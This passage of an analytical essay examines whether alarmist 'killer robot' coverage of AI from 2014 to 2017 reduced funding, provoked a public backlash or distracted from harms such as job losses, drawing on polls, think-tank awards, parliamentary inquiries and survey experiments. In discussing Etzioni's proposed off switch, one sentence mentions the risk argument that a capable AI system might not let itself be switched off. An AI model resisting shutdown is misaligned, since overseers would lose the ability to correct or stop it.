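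The newsletter's version misdates the prediction about any work a man can do. Muehlhauser's research shows that it comes from Herbert Simon in 1960, so nobody could have brought it back from Dartmouth four years earlier. Simon also said that people would keep an advantage in many jobs. The customers may still have been nervous, but the story is too unreliable to count as a case of fear ending support. If it is true, an overconfident researcher had made them afraid of losing their jobs to the machines.

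Fear of automation was widespread in the United States in the early 1960s, while ARPA was funding AI on an unprecedented scale. Garvey reports that a government bibliography listed more than 800 publications on automation and related changes from 1956 to 1963. In 1964, campaigners petitioned President Johnson about the risks of "cybernation", then a term for automation by computer. The fear faded in the late 1960s, when people realised that the promised machines were not coming, and ARPA began to cut its funding soon afterwards.

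So fear and funding rose and fell together, the opposite of what Atkinson's argument would predict, probably because both depended on the belief that very capable machines were close. The comparison is imperfect, since those Americans were worried about jobs rather than extinction, and a Cold War military agency had less need to please the public than a civilian one. Still, the episode shows that a government can keep funding a technology generously while it frightens many of its citizens.

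### Can a frightening story also be hype?

Alarming coverage could still have caused the kind of winter LeCun described. Readers who believe engineers are struggling to control a machine must also believe the machine is powerful. Mitch Waldrop, the journalist on the 1984 panel, had noticed this at a public seminar, where he met both wild hopes for computers and wild fears of them. He called exaggerated fears "the flip side of exaggerated expectations". Anyone who believed the 2017 stories about Facebook's chatbots came to fear and overestimate AI.

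Alarm has inflated expectations of AI at least once already, in the years before the second winter. At a conference in Tokyo in 1981, the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's and the leading promoter of expert systems, spoke there and praised the plan, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book arguing that the project could make Japan the world's dominant industrial power. Garvey thinks that "a threat is just as good as a promise", and that Feigenbaum turned to threats because promises about AI no longer impressed anyone.

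Feigenbaum's frightening book about Japanese computing helped bring on an AI winter by first attracting money to the field. The United States began a billion-dollar computing programme, and Feigenbaum later said that his book had been a huge influence in getting it started. A European programme of $1.5 billion and a British one of $500 million followed. In a review of the book, Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, pointed out that the abilities it described for future Japanese machines were nearly identical to those Simon and Newell had claimed for American ones in 1958. By the late 1980s the machines had again fallen short.

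The killer-robot stories of 2014 to 2017 resembled Feigenbaum's campaign only in part. He told people who controlled budgets what the machines would do and roughly when, so an investor could later compare an expert system with the claims made for it. The killer-robot stories described no product to invest in, and a warning that AI may threaten humanity in several decades sets no target that a company can miss next year. John McDermott said in 1984 that people dropped their science-fiction view of computers as soon as he asked how a program might help with their own work, and that potential funders were often more cautious than he was. If the same was true thirty years later, pictures of the Terminator raised investors' hopes less than the enthusiastic stories that Marcus and LeCun disliked.

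Enthusiasm was also easy to find. In June 2017, a few weeks before the chatbot story spread, Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, complained of an "era of enormous hype of deep learning", as Fortune (2017) reported. He was talking about companies that promised chatbots able to speak like people. In his view, the programs performed parlour tricks and could not "say anything true about the real world". In 2017, those promises were a better reason to expect a new winter than robot stories were.

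Some critics now think warnings of doom are good for fundraising. AI commentator Maria Sukhareva's *In Support of Yann LeCun* calls more recent warnings another type of hype, because they exaggerate the power a government or company could gain by investing. She offers this as a possibility and gives no evidence that any investor reasoned that way. But if she is right, such warnings have the opposite effect on funding from the one ITIF claimed, at least in the short run.

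### What happened to the money

The founding of OpenAI in December 2015 was the most awkward fact for ITIF, which accused Musk, among others, of drying up funding for AI. Musk and his associates set up OpenAI as a non-profit research company to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and pledged $1 billion to it. The money had been promised rather than spent, but Russell and Tegmark called the pledge arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history. ITIF did not mention it when announcing its nominees that same month, an omission that Gizmodo called telling.

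Alarm also brought in smaller sums. Musk's $10 million for safety research came in January 2015, and the Leverhulme Foundation later added $15 million. Atkinson had expected funding for controlling AI to survive, an exception that covers these sums but not OpenAI, which set out to build advanced AI as well as make it safe. Even dislike of the gloomy coverage attracted money. In February 2016 IBM backed a $5 million prize for useful AI, which The Christian Science Monitor's *$5 million prize for A.I. targets the 'dystopian conversation'* presented as an answer to the pessimists.

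Governments did not seem to be scared off either. In October 2016, two years after Musk talked about summoning the demon, the White House's science and technology council, the NSTC, published a survey of AI and a strategic plan for federally funded research. The plan does not show how much public money AI received in each year from 2014 to 2017, however, so the evidence that funding held up is better for private investment than for public research.

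By 2024, private investment in AI had clearly grown. Senator cites a figure of more than $252 billion for corporate investment that year, against his estimate of about $1 billion for 1985. The figures are not adjusted for inflation and may not count the same things, but those differences could not explain a 250-fold increase. Deep learning had not hit the wall that LeCun thought might lie ahead, or at least not one that stopped investors.

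By late 2025 people were asking whether AI was worth so much money. In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025) introduced a history of the Lighthill report by comparing it with the current debate over whether AI was a real leap in technology or a financial bubble. Senator thought that the boom might end in disillusionment, as the expert systems boom had, though he also allowed for a soft landing or for AI meeting every expectation. He cited a finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI trials were failing. If such failures make customers lose patience, AI could enter the kind of winter that LeCun described in 2013 and Schank in 1984.

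### Why the missing winter does not settle the matter

These figures rule out the strongest version of the fear, that headlines about killer robots would dry up funding for AI within a few years. They do not show that the headlines cost AI nothing, because money can grow quickly and still grow more slowly than it would have done otherwise. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a research budget would have grown by 30 per cent a year without the alarming stories and grew by 25 per cent with them. After three years the ratio of the actual budget to the one it might have been would be:

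(1.25 ÷ 1.30)³ ≈ 0.89

The budget would have almost doubled, so nobody would call it a winter, but it would still be 11 per cent smaller than it could have been. Nobody could detect such a loss from totals alone. The success of deep learning in those years could easily have hidden a modest effect of the coverage.

Private investment is also a poor test of what Atkinson feared. He was talking about legislators, who answer to voters, while Facebook, Google and Baidu could pay for research out of their profits whatever the public thought of robots. A proper test would require finding grants that officials refused or budgets that legislators cut, with records showing that fear of AI was among the reasons. Comparing countries where the press was more and less alarming might also help, if researchers could allow for other differences between them.

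The kind of winter LeCun described, caused by inflated expectations, takes longer to arrive. About fifteen years passed between Simon and Newell's predictions and the worst of ARPA's cuts, so the absence of a winter by 2017 was weak evidence that nobody had raised expectations too high. The absence of one by late 2026 is stronger evidence. If a crash did come now, it would be very hard to blame on Terminator coverage from 2014–2017, because companies have made so many larger promises since.

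Fear after a real accident could still end AI funding, as Russell and Tegmark suggested. Senator thinks that if companies race to deploy AI without understanding the risks, they will likely cause a disaster with a major loss of money or life, which would almost certainly lead to onerous regulation and "a drying up of funding". His phrase is very close to Atkinson's, but he expects the damage to come from something AI has done rather than from newspaper coverage.

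## Was a public backlash a reasonable fear?

In his 2014 essay, Etzioni worried that frightened people would hold AI back, whatever investors did. A public backlash here means hostility strong enough to bring restrictive laws, end public support for AI or make people refuse to use it. British researchers remembered a recent backlash against genetically modified (GM) crops. The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in 1998 and did not resume until 2004, and British supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their own-brand food, although most scientists thought GM food was safe to eat.

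### The comparison with GM food

In 2016 a committee of the House of Commons asked for evidence on robotics and AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest society of AI researchers, replied jointly with the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC). They feared the public would see robots and AI as a threat and reject them, as many people in Britain had rejected GM crops. They wanted early British programmes to focus on uses with clear social benefits and to publish the results.

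Their greater worry was that people who saw AlphaGo win would overestimate how much the software they used at work understood, which is closer to LeCun's complaint about hype than to Etzioni's about fear. They did not attribute the danger to killer-robot stories, and they mentioned recent reports about superintelligence only to say that such machines were many decades away.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that its chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened the first hearing on 24 May 2016 by quoting Musk on "summoning the demon". Nick Jennings, who sat on the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, told her that the kind of AI seen in films was an extremely long way off. He cited embryo research as a precedent that Britain had handled well, because the Warnock commission examined the ethics first and a regulator followed. With GM plants,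 he said, nobody had involved the public "early and quickly enough".

The physicist Jim Al-Khalili, newly elected president of the British Science Association, made the same comparison in September 2018. He warned of "a real danger of a public backlash against AI" (Laursen, 2018, *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash*).

The GM case shows that the public can reject a technology most scientists consider safe. It is weaker evidence that newspapers would be to blame for a backlash against AI, since Jennings's remedy was to consult people sooner, not to seek calmer headlines. Refusing GM food was also easy because shops sold ordinary food too, whereas a loan applicant cannot so easily refuse the bank's software. People who dislike AI but can't avoid it have more reason to ask for laws.

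### What the Stanford panel wrote

The most prominent statement of the fear came from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which appoints a panel every five years to assess the field. Etzioni and Brooks were among the seventeen members of the first panel. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), called the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional and found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It warned that a society that met AI mainly with "fear and suspicion" would make mistakes that slowed AI's development or drove it underground. Those mistakes would also impede work on making AI safe, so on this view fear of unsafe AI could make AI less safe.

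The panel returned to the subject in *Guidelines for the Future*, the closing pages of the AI100 report, where it considered pressure for "more" and "tougher" regulation inevitable. It warned that misunderstanding, "especially against a background of scare-mongering", could turn people against technologies that would benefit everyone, which it called "a tragic mistake". The panel gave no example there of anyone opposing a useful system because of a scare.

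The AI100 panel did have evidence about which kinds of law work. A study of privacy regulation in five countries had found that strict, detailed rules in Spain and France encouraged companies to do little more than avoid fines. The United States and Germany set vaguer goals but demanded openness and enforced the law, and companies there hired specialists and took more responsibility for privacy. (Deirdre Mulligan, who co-wrote the study, sat on the committee that commissioned the AI100 report.) The panel therefore did not oppose regulation as such, and Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Section III* that AI would require "new or retooled laws and policies".

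Some people thought organised opposition already existed. In *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, a summary of Littman's essay written for Brown University, Polhemus (2015) described open discussion as a tool against "the anti-AI movement", but did not say who belonged to it.

### The Luddite Award

ITIF, the think tank that expected alarm to cut off research funding, also accused those it called alarmists of turning the public against technology. It uses its annual Luddite Award to mock what it considers the year's worst obstruction of innovation. The ten nominees that ITIF (2015) announced on 21 December included "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, with Musk and Hawking as examples. Campaigners for a ban on killer robots were nominated separately, as was a group that opposed GM food, so ITIF had also compared alarm about AI to opposition to GM food.

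Visitors to ITIF's website voted for a month, and in January 2016 the alarmists won with 27 per cent. An even split among the ten nominees would have given each 10 per cent. But anyone could vote, and ITIF's announcement doesn't give the number who did, so the result can't be used to measure public opinion. If it reflects any backlash, the backlash was against the warnings.

Critics objected that the award misdescribed its winners. Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had made that point when ITIF announced the nominees. Atkinson, ITIF's president, partly agreed. He said that Musk and Hawking were of course not Luddites personally, and that it was hard to think of anyone who had invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research. But ITIF quoted him as saying that a remark like the one about the demon "takes us two steps back".

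A month later, ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, originally published on Medium, made a fuller attack. It called the label a smear and argued that the honest way to answer a distorted worry is to point out its errors. It compared the prize with the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used from 1975 to 1988 to ridicule government spending, including research grants. Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull thought those awards had made researchers afraid to take risks. The essay also defended the original Luddites, who smashed machines that threatened their jobs, and said that ITIF's prize had attracted little attention.

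The Independent's coverage of the result was muddled. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, wrote that ITIF had not named the two men as nominees, though it had. He also treated the alarmists and the weapons campaigners as one group, and wrote that the campaigners had warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators in their open letter of July 2015. The letter was about weapons that choose their own targets and an arms race to build them. Like ITIF, its signatories worried about a public backlash against AI, and they gave that risk as one reason to ban such weapons.

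### What people told pollsters

Many people in these years were uneasy about AI, but most did not expect it to wipe them out. In December 2014, just after Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed. Half said it probably would not and 27 per cent said it probably would, according to YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead*. Among people under 30, 38 per cent agreed with Hawking, compared with 17 per cent of those over 65.

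The most informative poll of the period was by Monmouth University, which telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. It asked how worried people were that intelligent machines might "eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried, while 55 per cent were not too worried or not worried at all. In this poll, the young were slightly less worried than the old. Worrying about a threat is different from thinking it will probably happen, and the two questions evidently drew agreement from different people.

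A British Science Association survey published in March 2016 found that 36 per cent of respondents thought AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). David Willetts, the association's chair, responded that "the public's fears need to be listened to", Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* reported. Like Jennings, Willetts wanted the public to take part in debates about new technology.

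Far more people worried about jobs than about extinction. In the British survey, 60 per cent expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. In Monmouth's, 72 per cent thought machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. Fifty-four per cent thought such machines would harm the quality of life, while 35 per cent thought they would improve it. When asked about AI's overall effect, 42 per cent expected more harm than good, 11 per cent more good than harm, and 43 per cent about as much of each.

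Monmouth also asked about five specific uses. Three quarters of the sample liked the idea of machines doing dangerous work such as coal mining, but 67 per cent thought self-driving delivery trucks were a bad idea, and 65 per cent disliked robotic nurses that decide when to give medicine. Fewer, 54 per cent, objected to armed drones that decide which buildings to attack. The drones should have drawn the most opposition if film robots were the main source of people's hostility.

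The trucks matter for Etzioni's argument, because he thought safer driving was one of the main benefits that fear could cost. In a later radio conversation with Tegmark, he said that better technology could prevent up to 80 per cent of roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States (KUOW's *Terrified of a future where machines rule?*). On those figures, the most that a year's delay could cost is:

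0.80 × 40,000 = 32,000 lives

That assumes the technology already works and every driver would have it. Even a small fraction of that number would be a serious loss, though, and two thirds of Monmouth's sample already opposed one form of the technology.

### Did the coverage make people afraid?

In 1987, Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 39 per cent said more harm. Monmouth's figure, after a year of warnings from Hawking and Musk, was 42 per cent, a difference within Monmouth's margin of error. The share expecting more good changed more, falling from 20 per cent to 11, but the polls were 28 years apart, so nobody can say how much of that fall came from the 2014 coverage.

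Monmouth also found that worry about AI as a threat to human existence hardly varied with how much people had heard about recent developments in AI: 44 per cent of those who had heard a lot were worried, 42 per cent of those who had heard a little and 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing. This suggests that news stories didn't create the fear, but it doesn't rule it out. College graduates had heard the most and worried much less than other people, so their education could have hidden an effect of the news. People who had heard about AI also hadn't necessarily seen Terminator-style coverage.

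Later research has not found a simple link between news and fear either. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) wrote that the media play a significant role in shaping opinion, but most of the studies they cited for this describe what the media published, not how it affected readers. Studies of audiences have had mixed results. One found that people in Taiwan who followed science news viewed AI more favourably, while another found that people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier.

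Hopeful stories about AI can also frighten people. *Scary Robots*, a study of British attitudes, covered eight common stories, four hopeful and four fearful. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary, the stories often made people anxious, and the benefits outweighed the risks in only two. So some of the hopeful stories must have worried people more than they pleased them.

Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts, asking them to rate short descriptions of what AI might do, such as create many jobs or consider humans a threat. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. They also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when they judged whether a development was good or bad overall. Better reporting might bring the two groups' estimates of risk closer together, but it would not make them give the same risk equal weight.

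To isolate the effect of the pictures, a researcher would have to give two randomly chosen groups the same article, illustrated with a Terminator for one group and a photograph of a real machine for the other. Some weeks later, the researcher would have to ask both groups which systems they would use and which laws they would support. A difference measured right after reading would be little evidence of a backlash, which requires lasting fear.

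### Who wanted regulation in 2017?

On 15 July 2017, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". He called for government to step in quickly and oversee its development (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*).

Musk again used a film image, this time to explain why abstract warnings failed. He said he kept sounding the alarm, but that until people saw "robots going down the street killing people" they would not know how to react, because the danger seemed "so ethereal". Space.com's headline for *Elon Musk* (2017) was that he wanted AI regulated before robots started "killing people", which turned his explanation into something close to a forecast.

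Musk's warnings annoyed AI researchers. Subbarao Kambhampati, who headed AAAI, said Musk's "megaphone" was distorting the public debate by focusing it on far-fetched takeovers. François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher at Google, wrote that AI made a few existing threats worse and that it was unclear whether it created new ones, and Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington tweeted "sigh" (Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* (2017)). None of these replies rejected regulation. Kambhampati thought proactive regulation was needed, according to AI Business' *AI Scientists reaction to Elon Musk*.

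Etzioni went further and proposed rules of his own in The New York Times on 1 September, then went through them a month later in his lecture at Stevens. He said the law should hold people responsible for what their AI does, so that "My AI did it" is no excuse after a car crash. He also said a program should disclose that it is not a person and should not pass on what it learns about people without their approval. His example was a robot vacuum cleaner that maps its owner's home, whose maker had considered selling the maps. In the lecture he added a rule against bias, which he had left out of the article partly for lack of space.

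Etzioni and Musk disagreed mainly about what to regulate. Musk wanted oversight of AI's development, while Etzioni wanted rules for its applications, arguing that research moves fast and that nobody can draw a clear line between AI and other software. Etzioni's approach suits cars and toys but works less well for the danger Musk had in mind, since a sufficiently capable system might do harm before anyone sold it as a product. Of Etzioni's proposals, only the off switch addressed that case, and the risk argument includes reasons to doubt that such a system would let itself be switched off.

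Other people thought Etzioni asked for too little regulation. That summer he and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, had published *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* in Issues in Science and Technology. They began by describing scholars who warned that AI would turn robots into "a master class", so a leading critic of Terminator coverage was now describing the warnings in the terms of that coverage. *Eyes on AI*, a reply in the same publication, agreed that existential fears did not justify regulating all development, but complained that the Etzionis gave the false impression that AI would need very little regulation. Oren Etzioni later called regulation necessary to prevent harm, but also "blunt and slow-moving", in *Point*, an article in Communications of the ACM.

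The Future of Life Institute did not seem obsessed with killer robots either. Twelve days after Musk's speech, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) discussed on its website whether governments could regulate AI before something went wrong, as they rarely do with food, drugs or cars. The near-term problems they listed were lost jobs, driverless cars, automated social media accounts and decisions made by algorithms.

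There was a real case for waiting to regulate AI. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the two main arguments, that AI was still at an early stage and that bad rules could deprive society of its benefits. The paper responds that governments already had AI policies, whether or not they called them that, and that some regulation, such as common standards that let industries work together, helps innovation.

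The British inquiry is one counterexample to Atkinson's claim that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers". Its members had heard AI compared to a demon, but *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report of October 2016, dealt with patients' data, biased algorithms, liability for driverless cars and autonomous weapons. The committee recorded that the trade body techUK feared regulation would stifle innovation, while the government's innovation agency reported a "genuine request from researchers and industries" for legal and ethical rules. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, told the committee that people trust airlines partly because airlines are highly regulated. Tania Mathias, by then the interim chair, said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars* (Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*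 (2016)).

### The prediction in 2026

Fear of extinction did increase, but years after the coverage that worried Etzioni. Monmouth University (2023) repeated its 2015 poll in early 2023 and found that the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten human existence had risen from 44 to 55 per cent. Opinion on jobs and the quality of life had hardly changed. In Britain, YouGov had been asking about threats to human survival for six years when the share of people naming AI as a top threat suddenly rose by ten points. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) connects this with headlines about a statement in which senior figures in the field compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

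The explanation is plausible for Britain, but it can't account for the American increase, because Monmouth published its figures in February and the statement appeared in May. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so many people had tried a capable AI program by the time of Monmouth's second poll.

Demand for regulation also grew. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that between 2022 and 2023 support for it rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republican local officials and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. Asked about particular policies, 80 per cent of the officials wanted stricter data privacy rules, 76 per cent wanted retraining for workers, and 72 per cent wanted rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Most of this is close to what Etzioni had proposed. In July 2026, *Regulating AI* (2026) cited a series of American and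 global surveys in which most people were more concerned than optimistic about AI's effect on everyday life. National policy in the United States had largely stalled by then, but many states had set up committees to study AI and recommend rules.

The clearest public hostility so far has been towards the data centers that run AI. In November 2026 Americans voted against them in local ballots. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Some voters may also have disliked AI, but people would have the same objections to any factory that used as much power and water.

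Members of Congress have proposed going further than the local voters. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control, and would forbid companies to deploy such systems unless they took part in the programme. Because it would restrict the technology itself and addresses catastrophic risk, it is closer to what Musk asked the governors for than to Etzioni's rules for applications.

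The Stanford panel feared a backlash of laws based on misunderstanding, so whether such a law would qualify depends on why legislators want it. A law that has officials test what a particular model can do is closer to the research agenda attached to the 2015 open letter than to anything in *The Terminator*. The warnings of 2014 may well have helped put catastrophic risk on Congress's agenda, but that would be an effect of the argument, and the film images may have played no part.

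Etzioni and his colleagues were right that the public might turn against parts of AI and that restrictions might follow. But people have not refused to use AI, and adoption has kept increasing across the economy. In 2026, opponents of data centers gave reasons that concerned their own electricity, water and air. Terminator framing may still have made some voters and legislators readier to think the worst of AI, though this is hard to detect in a poll. A historian could look for mentions of film robots in campaign leaflets, letters to members of Congress and transcripts of hearings.

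## Did killer-robot stories draw attention from nearer harms?

Frightening stories could do harm even if they turned no one against AI, by drawing attention away from more immediate problems. This was Ng's main complaint. Early in 2015 he called talk of an AI apocalypse a distraction from serious issues, above all the loss of jobs, and gave truck drivers as his example.

Ng told The Ringer that every earlier wave of disruption had created many new jobs, but that he worried about a mismatch between those jobs and the people who needed them. In March 2016 he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". Higginbotham reported that Ng liked the idea of a basic income but doubted that the United States was ready for one, so he suggested that the government pay people to study instead. Ng told TIME the problem was so large that he was tempted to talk about nothing else.

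He also thought public attention mattered. He told his San Francisco audience in July 2017 that many of the people about to lose their jobs did not understand AI and so did not know "that they're in the crosshairs" (Zerega). Workers who do not see a change coming will not retrain for it or ask their government for help.

By 2017 Ng was also saying that people used "evil AI" hype to whitewash job losses, as Lynch (2017) reported from Stanford. In 2015 he had described killer-robot stories as a distraction, but now he was accusing people of distracting the public on purpose. Either charge could be true without the other, since the stories could distract people without anyone intending it, and a company might try to distract the public and fail.

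### What would have to be true

Killer-robot stories could have had the effect Ng described only if people's attention was limited, the stories took up much of it, and people would otherwise have given that attention to the nearer harms.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether attention is limited. They found that as attention to the disease rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. So one threat can draw attention away from another without making people care less about it. But a pandemic that closed schools and offices draws far more attention than a story about a chatbot.

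Alarming stories may not hold people's attention for long, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups, concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health raised concern more. They studied campaign messages rather than news, but if readers in 2015 reacted the same way, killer-robot stories may have drawn many clicks without holding readers' attention for long.

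Whether nearer harms would have received the attention depends partly on how editors fill their pages. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a news site publishes 200 stories a week, of which 20 are about AI and four of those are about AI and jobs. One week it runs ten extra killer-robot stories and drops ten others to make room. If the editors cut evenly across the whole site, the expected loss of stories about AI and jobs is:

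10 × (4 ÷ 200) = 0.2

If they cut only other stories about AI, the loss is ten times as large:

10 × (4 ÷ 20) = 2

Ng's claim is much stronger if editors gave AI a more or less fixed amount of room, because killer-robot stories would then have replaced half of the coverage he wanted. If editors made extra room for these stories, they would mostly have displaced coverage of other subjects, such as football and politics.

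### The Zurich experiments

The best evidence on individual readers comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The paper reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

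Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about AI's immediate harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The headlines were based on real ones, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

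Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. If killer-robot stories distract people, those who had read about existential risk should have given the immediate harms lower ratings. The main effects of the existential-risk headlines were:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
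|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
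| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted p because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by chance.

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, but only one of the seven results for immediate harm was in the direction Ng's claim implies. That result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 that the result should not be ignored for missing it.

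The better reason to discount it is that the third experiment, with more people, did not repeat it. The published effect and its unadjusted P of 0.45 allow a rough estimate of the range within which the true effect probably lies:

0.11 ± 1.96 × (0.11 ÷ 0.76) ≈ −0.17 to +0.39

(A P of 0.45 corresponds to 0.76 standard errors.) A drop of 0.42 lies well outside that range. However, the two experiments differed. The second included Britons, and its participants rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the third rated all of them.

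Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had seen. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### What the experiments leave out

Hoes and Gilardi tested concern about immediate harms, not the attention Ng was talking about. They asked every participant directly about these harms, which brought them to mind. Someone who read only Terminator-style stories about AI might have told a pollster that job losses were serious without having thought about them all week. The findings about climate change and COVID-19 suggest that this can happen.

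The control group is also a problem. Comparing people who read alarming headlines with people who read none tests whether the headlines reduce a worry people already have. Ng complained that people were reading about killer robots *instead of* jobs, so a comparison with the group that read about immediate harms would be closer to his claim. Even that comparison would cover only a few minutes, while Ng was describing a public conversation that went on for years.

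In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on treating AI as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accepted that the experiments weigh against a simple form of distraction in individual readers. But they thought the results left open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They contrasted the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. Such a gap could open in a ministry or a foundation even if newspaper readers remained as worried about bias as before.

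### Newspapers and governments

There is no good evidence that newspapers limited AI to a fixed amount of space when Ng made his argument. The New York Times increased its coverage of AI after 2009, and Fast and Horvitz found that concern about AI's effect on work grew in the paper alongside concern about loss of control. This fits the opposing view, that the two worries rose together because both depend on the belief that AI is becoming powerful. Ng could still be right, because coverage of jobs might have grown even faster without the killer-robot stories.

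Ng himself had little trouble getting press coverage of job losses. When he made his Mars comparison in San Francisco in 2016, Higginbotham covered it under a headline about robots taking people's jobs. In January 2017, Fortune published another interview with him in *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones* (Lashinsky, 2017). That week, The Ringer's interviewer raised the subject before Ng did, saying there was a lot of public anxiety about it.

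The people Ng might have blamed for the distraction were also discussing jobs. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a participant's account on Slate Star Codex, reports that most of the economists there seemed convinced that technological unemployment was real, important and already happening. A few cited a recent paper by Daron Acemoglu, which estimated that robots had large negative effects on American employment and wages.

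One of those economists, Andrew McAfee of MIT, told the meeting that he was less concerned with "Terminator scenarios", and that on current trends "people are going to rise up well before the machines do". The remark appears in an extract from a WIRED report, posted on the discussion site MetaFilter as *The AI threat isn't Skynet, it's the death of the middle class* (2017). *Plutocratic Insurgency Note No. 3* (Bunker and Bunker, 2017) quoted the same report as an account of how automation was hollowing out the middle class.

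By then, writers were using killer robots to introduce articles about jobs, as WIRED did with Skynet in a headline. That June, the investor Kai-Fu Lee similarly opened *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times essay about economic inequality, by complaining that people's worries about AI too often resembled "the plot of a sci-fi thriller" (Lee, 2017). The more sober critics of AI may have reached some readers because they could argue against the film version.

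These examples show that jobs received prominent coverage, but they don't establish whether it was enough. In *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?*, Rahtz (2017), who was studying AI in Zurich, wrote that the worries of economists, philosophers and the mass media had together left him with "a persistent sense of unease". His experience as one reader slightly supports Ng's view, because he had plainly heard about more than one danger and found it hard to keep them all in mind at once.

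The Facebook chatbot scare would allow a proper test. It broke at the end of July 2017 for reasons that had nothing to do with employment, and some outlets ignored it. A researcher could count articles about AI and jobs in the weeks before and after, in outlets that ran the scare and outlets that did not:

effect = (after − before, outlets that ran it) − (after − before, outlets that did not)

A clearly negative number would mean that the scare had displaced coverage of jobs. One week of noisy data might not be enough to detect this effect, so the researcher would need to repeat the count for several other scares, such as the one over the 2015 open letter.

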